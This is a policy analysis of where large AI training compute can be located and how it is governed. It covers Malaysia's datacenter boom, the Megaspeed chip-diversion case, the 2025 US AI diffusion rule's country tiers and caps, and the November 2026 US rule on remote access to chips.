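Johor is the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Many of Asia's undersea cables land in Singapore, so it is an obvious place for datacenters, but it has little land and limited power. From 2019 to 2022 Singapore's government in effect stopped approving new datacenters, and in 2023 it allowed a first batch of only about 80 megawatts. Johor had land and electricity and could reach Singapore's cables overland, so much of the demand moved there. After October 2022 Johor also attracted Chinese companies that could no longer buy the best American chips. The two sources of demand overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

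Malaysia approved datacenter investments of RM1.25 billion (about $300 million) in 2021, or 0.4% of all approved investment, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. According to the newspaper's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), data and cloud projects came to RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2% of the total, and roughly 60% of the country's datacenters are in Johor.

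Most of Malaysia's approved datacenter capacity does not exist yet. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) counts 55 operating datacenters out of 117 approved projects. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, put the maximum demand of all 117 at 23,500 megawatts, while the industry puts existing capacity at 1,400 megawatts. If both figures are right, Malaysia has built about 6% of the capacity it has approved.

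Datacenter approvals had also slowed before the events of November. Datacenters made up 43.9% of approved investment in the first half of 2026, which implies only about 21% in the third quarter. One quarter is weak evidence, since a few very large projects can move the figure, but any later fall in approvals will not be entirely due to US pressure.

Electricity and water already limited the boom. A former manager of a Malaysian project told The Straits Times that operators may have contracted for far more power than they needed, because locking in the price could be worth more than the penalty for unused power. In October 2026 Johari told Parliament that datacenters would have to pay for all the electricity they had contracted for. In late 2025 Johor's government said it would stop approving the types of datacenter that use the most water. The state has since had the country's first protest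 against an AI datacenter, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*.

These limits restrict how much an operator can build but do not require anyone to check what its customers compute. The charge for unused power may make operators less selective about customers, because leaving a hall empty costs more when the operator has to pay for the electricity anyway.

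### What officials did not know

Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and it has not required datacenters to name their end users. People in the industry told The Straits Times they estimated that about half of the 1,400 megawatts of datacenter capacity served the Chinese market.

That half includes much more than AI. Several unnamed industry and government sources estimated that ByteDance leases about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor. But a source familiar with DayOne, a Singapore-based operator with large sites there, said that TikTok accounted for less than 40% of DayOne's bookings and used the space for ordinary processors rather than AI chips. The 90% estimate looks too high, because American cloud companies are also building in the state, but nobody outside the industry can check it.

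The government can't check it either. Johari told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips" (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). A week earlier, his ministry had said it did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China (The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026)).

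Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that this was understandable because the law had not required operators to disclose their customers, and most had promised those customers confidentiality. Many operators also offer *colocation*, renting space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers. These operators may know little about who ultimately uses the servers.

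Speedmatrix shows how many companies can stand between a government and a user. It is the Malaysian arm of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia computing. Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts from its landlord, DayOne, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*, and the trade ministry says Speedmatrix imported its own servers and chips. To find out who was using the hall, an official would have had to go to DayOne, then to Speedmatrix, then to whoever rented computing from the group. Speedmatrix would hold the billing records that Heim and colleagues hoped to use for oversight, while DayOne would know mainly how much electricity Speedmatrix drew.

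Under the earlier assumptions about power and speed, 18 megawatts could power about 13,700 H100s, which would reach the EU's compute threshold in about three weeks. The number of chips Speedmatrix installed is not public, and nothing suggests that it trained its own model.

During the boom, Nvidia asked for more information than the Malaysian government did. It requires its cloud partners to provide some know-your-customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. But Nvidia has mixed motives, because it also wants to sell more chips.

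### Chinese models trained in Southeast Asia

In 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge of the work, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian datacenters, including some in Malaysia and Singapore. According to TechSpot's summary of the report, the shift had been under way since April, when the United States tightened its controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

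Chinese companies usually leased computing from non-Chinese operators that kept legal control of the hardware. Owning the hardware would have been harder. In May 2026 BIS told exporters that chips bound for a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary had needed a licence since 2023, according to Quartz (2026).

DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the latest restrictions and could still train in China. The other companies increasingly used Chinese chips to run finished models, where having the best hardware matters less. These details support the view that the companies went abroad for chips. If they had been escaping Chinese rules on AI, DeepSeek would have had the same reason to leave, and the type of chip would not have mattered.

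Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) cites research estimating that datacenters in Malaysia and other foreign locations provide about 24% of China's AI computing capacity. The article does not say who did the research, so the figure deserves little weight.

It is unclear whether these were split training runs. People familiar with the work said that "portions" of the large training runs took place offshore. That could mean that two sites exchanged updates, but it could equally mean that a company did one stage of training in Johor and the next in China. Nothing in the published account suggests synchronisation across a border. The account does show that large developers will trust a datacenter rented from a foreign landlord with a valuable model. Whether they would do so was one of the doubts about compute havens.

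### A permit for chips that leave

Washington's first concern in Malaysia was smuggling. In July 2025, after allegations that restricted chips were passing through the country to China, Malaysia responded to American pressure by requiring a permit for American AI chips leaving the country.

Later accounts conflict on the dates. In November 2026, The Straits Times reported that the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, had referred to additional requirements of July 2026 on the export, transit and transshipment of American AI chips. His description fits the 2025 permit so closely that the later year is probably a mistake, although a second set of requirements is possible. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* is more seriously wrong to claim that Malaysia admits to having no specific law against re-exporting chips, because the permit is such a rule, made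 under a 2010 law on strategic trade.

The permit's weakness is that Malaysia kept no matching record of chips coming in. A customs officer can refuse an exporter who applies for a permit, but if 1,000 chips arrive and 200 leave in crates labelled as something else, the officer has no import record to show that 200 are missing.

The permit also does not cover remote access, because a Chinese developer that trains a model in Johor and downloads the weights exports no chips. Johari said on 12 November that if Speedmatrix had bought chips for its own use in datacenters, he could not see under what law Malaysia would investigate it. He seems to have been right about Malaysian law at the time.

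### The Megaspeed investigation

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export control violations. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean officers. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. No charges are known.

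On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will normally refuse any application to supply them. The rule, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's blog post *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), is based on a "significant risk" of diversion. The department did not claim to have proved that any diversion took place.

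Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. One of the other six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba that had invested in Megaspeed. Alibaba told Bloomberg that the listing was "erroneous" because Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and it promised to challenge the decision (The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*). Alibaba began renting Nvidia computing through Megaspeed in 2022, according to a report cited in Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Such rentals were common, and Washington had tolerated them for years. The smuggling allegation is separate and much more serious.

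Malaysia's position changed quickly. On 10 November Johari said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that three days later his ministry said it had never cleared either company and was checking with customs whether their chips had left the country. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there was no sign that they had. After the listing, at the ministry's direction, operators were told not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven companies.

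The American list placed three of the companies in Malaysia, but the Malaysian government recognised only two. The third, PT Megaspeed International, has a name that begins with "PT", the prefix Indonesian companies use.

Poor communication between governments slowed the case. Singapore said it had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States when it looked into Megaspeed in 2025. Malaysia said in November 2026 that neither the United States nor Singapore had sent it a formal request. The time from the start of the American investigation to the listing was nearly two years, if not longer, which is enough for about seven training runs of 100 days each.

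### The rack in Shanghai

On 27 November Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai datacenter linked to a former Megaspeed executive held a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow to go to China. Bloomberg had found the rack's serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, said the numbers matched a shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 (The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*).

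Gigabyte did not name the customer and declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. It said the rack should not have gone to Shanghai and that it did not know how the rack got there. Gigabyte had asked for written promises against diversion. According to The Rakyat Post, it had shipped the rack as a sample with all the required permits.

This is stronger evidence than the Entity List because it concerns a particular machine. The Malaysian purchase came after the July 2025 permit rule, and the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, says Malaysia approved none of the shipments in question. If he is right and the rack reached China through Malaysia, somebody took it out despite the rule.

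This is only one rack, and its 72 chips are about as fast as 180 H100s at 16-bit precision. That is less than 1% of the computing power the Californian developer wants at its foreign site. The case shows that an export permit and a written promise can both fail, but it doesn't show how often they do.

### What the pressure cost

The new American licence requirement for chip shipments took effect on 19 November, and datacenters that serve Chinese customers had 90 days to obtain their own licences. A week later the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The newspaper's three sources did not know whether the halt was temporary, and Nvidia declined to comment. An executive at a cloud provider complained that the deadline was approaching and nobody knew how to apply for the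 licence (CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*).

Lenders had reacted before the rules took effect. By 13 November, banks had paused about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian datacenters, banking executives told The Straits Times. One said no lender would finance a company once the United States had begun investigating it. YTL Power, whose parent group is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value that week. DayOne paused its stock market listing.

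Some of the lost business was Chinese. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company, had planned to lease advanced computing to ByteDance, but two people told the Financial Times that bankers had stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project. Indian Defense News suggests that a long halt in shipments could also affect the plans of Firmus Grid, an Nvidia-backed company that had two Malaysian projects meant to support the American company OpenAI.

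The damage to the whole economy looks small. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in the worst case (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). That case assumes six months of disruption at working datacenters and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. Malaysia's economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. CIMB still expected Malaysia to lose more than any other country in Southeast Asia.

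Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expected American cloud companies to keep building, and counted 12.3 gigawatts of planned projects that had already secured electricity. But the former project manager in Shanghai thought that up to half of the capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. They probably disagree because they know different customers, since the builders that Kenanga follows work mostly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

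### What Malaysia has promised to collect

On 12 November Johari announced that Malaysia would write disclosure duties for datacenters into law. He later limited the duties to chips subject to American export controls. The Digital Ministry is drafting a separate bill on the wider governance of the datacenter industry, which it expects to bring to Parliament in 2027 if the cabinet agrees.

| Information | Malaysian measure | Status in early December 2026 |
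|---|---|---|
| American AI chips leaving the country | Export permit | In force since July 2025 |
| US-controlled chips coming in | Operators report the number | Planned |
| Operator, location and electricity use | Operators report them | Planned |
| Customers | The ministry gathers details from operators | Beginning |
| Chips outside American controls | None announced | |
| Models trained and FLOP used | None announced | |

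Meanwhile, on 30 November, Johari urged Nvidia to reveal its Malaysian buyers, and the next day he told Parliament that he had asked Washington for a list. This was a sensible shortcut, because Nvidia's records already exist. But a list of buyers would not necessarily reveal who uses the chips, since it would include companies like Speedmatrix and leave out the customers who rent from them.

Colocation will also make the planned disclosures harder to collect. A landlord can report its own electricity use, but it has to ask its tenants about their chips and rely on what they say about the final users. Tan recommended a confidential reporting system so that operators could identify the affected sites without exposing their clients' business secrets. That might reduce the industry's resistance, but someone would still have to check the reports.

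### What moved Malaysia

Amir told Bloomberg on 25 November, "We will comply." A week earlier, Johari had told operators that anyone unwilling to follow the American rules should not operate in Malaysia (The Straits Times).

American pressure is the most plausible reason for Malaysia's 2025 permit and its disclosure plan. The permit followed demands from Washington, and Malaysia was already expecting new controls when the plan came. The plan also covers only the chips that the United States controls, whereas a government that wanted to understand its own datacenters would want to know about the other chips too.

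CIMB's estimate suggests that fear of lost growth doesn't fully explain Malaysia's response. Malaysia's relations with the United States affected more than one industry's supply of chips. American companies were its largest foreign investors in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion of approved projects, compared with about RM38 billion each from China and Singapore. The government may also have welcomed more control over an industry that was using a lot of electricity. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, argued that tougher controls could help Malaysia sell itself as a secure place for AI investment.

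Private companies acted before the government did. Bridge Data Centres, another operator, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February 2026, after the American investigation began, and its American lenders then tightened their loan terms. DayOne began contacting its own lenders on 24 November, immediately after the listing, and told them it would end Speedmatrix's contracts within 90 days. Neither operator needed a Malaysian law to act. Where datacenters depend on foreign loans, American pressure may work faster through banks than through the host government.

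Malaysia gave way only in part. On 1 December Anwar told Parliament he would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese companies from investing and making chips in the country, according to Head Topics' *Malaysia asks US for list of Nvidia chip importers*. Johari told datacenter operators to carry on with their projects because they could still use chips outside the restrictions. If such chips become good enough for large training runs, the United States will have less leverage from withholding the restricted ones.

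### The models remain unreported

Suppose the Californian developer rents a hall in Johor for its 22,000 foreign H100s. Under the planned law, the operator would report the chips and their electricity use, which would average 29 megawatts, and the ministry might also learn the developer's name. An official could then calculate that the chips can perform about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. But the report would not show whether the chips were training a model or answering questions for a chatbot, and it would not cover the other 22,000 chips in California.

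This may not matter much for the Californian developer, because SB 53 requires it to report to California anyway. The local company, which has no American or Chinese owner, is a harder case. It could rent the same hall from a Malaysian operator, with an American licence for the chips if it needed one, and Malaysian rules would not require it to disclose the model.

Malaysia could close part of this gap by adding a question about large training runs to the disclosure law while officials are still drafting it. The operator could pass the question on to any customer with, say, more than 10,000 H100s or their equivalent. Neither the US government nor any safety regulator is known to have asked for that.

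## The country tiers of the 2025 AI diffusion rule

Almost two years before its dispute with Malaysia, the United States wrote a rule that would have capped how many advanced chips Malaysia could receive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI diffusion rule, sorted every country into one of three groups and limited how much computing power companies could gather in most countries. It is the most complete attempt so far to decide by law where large amounts of compute may be located. President Biden's administration published the rule on 15 January 2025, in its last week in office, and it was never enforced.

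Earlier controls aimed to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of China, while the new rule dealt with large numbers of chips everywhere else. BIS argued that any export of the means to produce advanced AI, even to an ally with good export controls, carried some risk of theft or diversion. But it also wanted foreign companies to benefit from AI and expected American developers to need big clusters abroad.

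### Three groups of countries

| Group | Members | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First group | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence for companies based in the group, if they sign a certificate |
| Middle countries | Everyone else, including India, Brazil, Malaysia, the Emirates, Poland and Iceland | A licence, up to a national cap, with some exceptions |
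| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | A licence that BIS would normally refuse |

BIS chose the 18 partners because their governments had measures against diversion and because it expected their companies to use AI in ways that served shared interests. Oversight of AI training was not a criterion. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were included, although the EU AI Act applies in all 27. Of the twelve possible hosts compared earlier, only Norway was among the 18.

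The French exemption depended on where a company was based as well as where it built, so an Emirati company building in France would not have qualified. French companies had to certify that they would not rent out their chips to customers based outside the first group for training closed models with more than 10^26 FLOP. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private.

### How a middle country could get chips

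There were four main routes, and the limits look more concrete in H100s, at 15,832 TPP each:

| Route | Limit in the rule | H100s in one middle country | H100s in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per recipient a year | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027 | 49,900 | 249,500 |
| National approval | Up to 5.06 billion TPP per company per country by 2027 | 320,000 | 1.6 million |
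| Universal approval, for a company that owns a million H100s | 7% of its chips in any one middle country, 25% in all of them | 70,000 | 250,000 |

Small orders needed no licence. BIS counted this allowance by ultimate owner, so a group of companies could not claim it again for each subsidiary, and the total was the same for five countries as for one. On the earlier assumptions, the 1,700 H100s it allowed would perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, a little over half the EU's compute threshold.

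For larger orders under ordinary licences, BIS would normally approve applications until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. A government that gave satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips could have its cap raised by up to 100%. Every middle-tier country started with the same cap, including India, with more than a billion people, and Iceland, with about 400,000.

The two company approvals allowed much more. A company from any country not under an arms embargo could become a *national validated end user*, provided its government had an arrangement with Washington. The end user's quota rose from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to the 2027 figure in the table. BIS set these quotas to stay about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need.

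A *universal validated end user* had to come from the first group. One approval let it build datacenters almost anywhere, as long as at least 75% of its controlled chips stayed in the first group and no single middle country held more than 7%. American companies also had to keep at least half of those chips in the United States. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips under either approval did not count towards the host's national cap. The cap therefore limited how many chips local buyers and unapproved companies could have, but a middle country could still become a large host for Microsoft or Google.

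### One run in five middle countries

The caps would not have stopped the local company from the earlier example from splitting its 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP training run across five middle countries, or even two. The run needs 44,000 H100s. With five countries, each would host 8,800 chips, or 18% of each cap. With two, each would host 22,000, or 44%.

They would have allowed a much larger one. If a developer had somehow obtained the entire cap in all five countries, it would have had 249,500 chips:

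249,500 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days

Each site would have needed about 65 megawatts. Five caps add up to 3.95 billion TPP, though a split run would have wasted some of that computing and other customers would have wanted some of the chips. A national validated company's quota for the second half of 2026 was between 3.5 and 4.3 billion TPP, which BIS regarded as a year behind the frontier. By BIS's reckoning, one country's cap was far too small for a frontier run, but five together roughly matched what the most advanced models needed in late 2025. The caps limit how many chips can be concentrated in one country, but low-communication training reduces the need to concentrate them.

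The rule also controlled model weights. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP required a licence, even if the model was made abroad on American chips. BIS would normally have refused a licence to a company based in a middle-tier country. The local company's run would have passed 10^26 FLOP about two-thirds of the way through. From then on, each synchronisation across a border would arguably have been an export of controlled weights, although the company's lawyers might have disputed whether a list of changes to the weights counts as weights.

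That control had large exceptions. It did not cover published weights, or closed models trained with less computing than would be needed to match the best published model. Each open model that beat the previous best would therefore have raised the control's computing threshold.

The Californian developer would have faced tighter limits if it had built its own sites under a universal approval. It could have put no more than 25% of its chips in middle countries overall, and no more than 7% in any one of them. With 44,000 chips, that would have allowed 11,000 overall and 3,080 per country. To place 22,000 chips in a single middle country, the developer would have had to own about 314,000. Spreading the 22,000 evenly over five countries would have lowered that to 88,000, because the 25% limit would have applied first. A developer that rented chips could have avoided these limits, because they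 applied to the owner, and the largest cloud companies own far more than 314,000 chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidelines for validated companies barred them from training a closed model above the threshold "in whole or in part" outside the first group of countries without permission, whether they owned or rented the compute. A developer therefore could not have avoided the restriction by doing a tenth of the run in each of five countries. By contrast, the cloud reports under Executive Order 14110 had covered only models trained in a single datacenter.

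The guidelines did permit fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) up to 25% of the original FLOP, and they allowed companies to rent out chips for running models. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning would have counted as training or as running a model, since a site that produces attempts for a model to learn from is mostly running the model. The terms for ordinary licences included no similar ban, although BIS could attach conditions to any licence. The local company might therefore have had fewer restrictions on what it trained than an approved company with better security.

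### Larger quotas in exchange for security

The approvals were a trade. A company received a bigger quota and fewer licence applications, and in return accepted duties that few datacenters in a loosely governed country would otherwise have had:

- Server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- An accredited outside assessor had to certify the site's security every year.
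- The company had to vet staff, keep usage logs and store the weights of the largest closed models on machines that no other organisation used.
- It had to remove Chinese advanced chips from its supply chain.
- Twice a year it had to give BIS a count of its chips by site. BIS could audit its records and buildings.

These duties address two of the problems that came up in Malaysia. An official with half-yearly counts would at least know how many chips should be in a building, and a company that kept usage logs could show them to an investigator.

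But the duties protected chips and weights from theft, and none concerned whether a model was dangerous. A validated company could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP in Malaysia without telling BIS or the host government about the run, testing the model for dangerous abilities, or reporting an accident. BIS did not ask middle countries to introduce any such requirement, even in exchange for a doubled cap. For a safety regulator, the ban on larger closed models would have been more useful than any of the rule's reporting requirements, because it kept those runs in countries friendly to the United States, though several of those countries had no rule on training either.

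### The objections and the replies

Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as BIS announced it. Nvidia and AMD argued that limits on American chips could push countries towards Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Both companies stood to lose sales, but their argument is a serious objection to any plan that uses chips to control havens, because a host that has changed suppliers no longer has a reason to comply with US demands.

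Events since then suggest that the danger was not immediate. In 2025 large Chinese developers were going to Southeast Asia to train on Nvidia chips, which they would have had little reason to do if Chinese chips were an adequate substitute. The Trump administration also tried to close off the Chinese alternative. On the day it announced the end of the rule, it issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls, Nextgov reports. The objection is stronger over a longer period, because a country that expected to stay under a cap for years would have had good reason to look for another supplier and help it improve.

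Countries in the middle tier objected to their status as well as to the import caps. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent a message to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI. The European Commission complained about "second-tier status" and said EU countries were no security risk. It had a good case, because Poland and Germany belong to the same market and apply the same AI Act, yet only Germany could import without a cap.

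The rule itself contained BIS's answer to the middle countries. A government could double its cap by giving assurances, its companies could apply for national approval, and American cloud companies could build there under their own quotas. The rule also put no new limits on using advanced models over the internet, so people in middle countries could keep doing that. These provisions probably would not have satisfied a government that wanted its own computing, because American ownership of the datacenters was one of the things many such governments were trying to avoid.

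BIS under President Trump called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Biden-era estimate was that the rule would add 800 submissions to the agency's workload. That count is plausible because small orders, most sales to allies, and chips passing through factories on their way to a customer were exempt from licensing. But it is a poor measure of the cost of meeting the security standards, which would have been the larger burden.

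Some AI companies publicly supported the rule, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), but WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) reports that others predicted it would weaken America's competitive position.

### From announcement to rescission

The rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May the Department of Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives the department's reasons as regulatory burden, harm to innovation and friction with countries in the second tier.

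The rule stayed on the books for another 18 months because the announcement did not repeal it. Companies had to make their own "risk-based decisions" about compliance, as the law firm Pillsbury put it.

Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft that would have set requirements by order size instead of by country tier. Orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have received quick approval. Buyers placing larger orders would have had to disclose how they used their infrastructure and admit American inspectors. Once one organisation reached 200,000 chips in one country, governments would have had to negotiate, and the buyer would have had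 to invest in American AI infrastructure. An official told Reuters that the plan had never got past an early draft.

The November 2026 rule on remote access formally rescinded the diffusion rule, which it states "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) confirms that the rescission also ended the worldwide licensing framework.

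### What an unused rule can teach

The diffusion rule is useful mainly as a drafting example. It shows that a government can write a limit that follows a company's ultimate owner across borders, and that the words "or in part" can bring a split training run within a ban. It also shows the mistake of setting a separate cap for each country without working out what several caps would allow together.

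The rule provides almost no evidence about how many companies would have accepted its security duties, how many governments would have offered assurances, or how quickly BIS would have noticed a cluster being used for prohibited training. BIS set up a public dashboard to show how much of its cap each country had used, but last updated it on 15 January 2025, the day the rule appeared. The government had also added codes for the two company approvals to its export-filing system, according to the notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*. Much of the system relied on written promises, like the ones Gigabyte collected, and on companies' own counts of their chips.

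The boom that followed is also poor evidence, because many of the builders in Malaysia were American companies that could have used their own quotas under the rule. In the Gulf, Washington approved 35,000 GB300s for G42, equivalent to about 87,500 H100s. That is well over the rule's default cap for the whole UAE, but G42 might have obtained national approval instead.

An outgoing administration issued the rule a few days before a president from the other party took office. The rule also faced strong opposition, including from America's largest chip designer and the European Commission. A cap introduced early in an administration's term, with more US allies in the first group, might have lasted longer, so the rule's short life does not show that caps on countries are politically impossible.

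## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The diffusion rule would have limited how many chips most countries could have. Its replacement, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", sets no national caps and is mainly about who uses the chips. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign datacenter that gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also counts separate datacenters together when they work as one, so it is directly relevant to split training runs.

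It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately, though the public can comment until 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale reads this unusual statement as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it.

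### BIS's earlier position on rented chips

BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore remotely use one located in Johor.

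BIS then gradually moved away from this position. In October 2023 it required a licence for advanced chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. In May 2025 it warned that supplying a cloud provider that trained AI models for such companies was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence use, and that a foreign company doing such training could be added to the Entity List (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). In January 2026 the conditions for selling certain chips to China included checks by the buyer against unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

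BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording always covered some rentals. On its reading, chips are exported "for" a Chinese company if that company is the datacenter's main remote user, meaning it uses more than 50% of the computing. BIS wants anyone who broke this rule to come forward. A National Law Review (2026) commentary points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing, and many operators will have relied on the older advice. The May 2025 warning also fits badly with BIS's claim, since there was little point in calling a rental a warning sign if it was already illegal. But the two don't strictly contradict each other, because a Chinese customer using less than half of a datacenter's computing would have been outside the 2023 rule on either reading.

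### The 12 million TPP test

The new control, section 744.24 of the export rules, uses an absolute amount instead of a share. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a datacenter that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of access to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The group has 22 members, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), and for export purposes China includes Hong Kong.

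The old and new controls catch different rentals:

| A Chinese company rents | Share of the datacenter | TPP | 2023 control, as BIS reads it | New control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 H100s | 60% | 9.5 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 2,000 of 100,000 H100s | 2% | 31.7 million | Not covered | Covered |
| 22,000 of 30,000 H100s | 73% | 348 million | Covered | Covered |

Nvidia's 49% limit on its cloud partners' Chinese business would keep a partner just below the old threshold, but a large partner could exceed the new threshold by using a few percent of its chips for Chinese customers.

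WilmerHale calls the threshold of twelve million TPP "notably low". Four racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips exceed it, according to the National Law Review commentary. The 758 H100s that would exceed it need only about 1 megawatt, whereas BIS's guidance of May 2025 had directed exporters' attention to datacenters above 10 megawatts.

The test seems to use the combined total for all covered companies at a datacenter, so two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together exceed the threshold. A customer with 700 H100s stays below it however long it keeps them, although on the earlier assumptions it would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 14 months.

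BIS decides applications case by case and allows none of its usual licence exceptions. The rule still applies after the chips are delivered. If an operator in Jakarta starts renting 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company a year after buying them, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence. A seller that ships without a licence has to warn the buyer of this requirement in writing.

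The control does not cover datacenters in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company could therefore rent 22,000 H100s in Virginia without a licence under section 744.24, but not in Johor. American authorities can at least inspect a building in Virginia, but the 2024 proposal to make its operator report such a customer never became law.

### The first 90 days

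Datacenters that already provided "significant" computing power to covered companies when the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule does not define "significant" here. A&O Shearman thinks it is reasonable to assume that the term includes anything above 12 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for this 90-day period.

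WilmerHale raises the more basic problem that the rule does not identify the prohibition these licences would lift. An operator that has rented the same chips to the same Chinese customer since 2025 is not exporting anything or changing how anyone uses the chips. The penalty also affects future chip purchases, so an operator that plans to buy more American chips has a strong reason to apply, while one that plans to run its present chips until they wear out has less to lose.

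### Ownership checks

To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a seller must obtain the results of the datacenter's know-your-customer checks and be able to give them to BIS. The checks have to establish whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. According to the National Law Review commentary, BIS included indirect control so that companies could not avoid the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

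If the datacenter operator will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This reverses the situation in Malaysia, where operators could cite confidentiality and keep buying chips. An operator can still withhold its customers' names, but a careful seller will then refuse to sell it chips.

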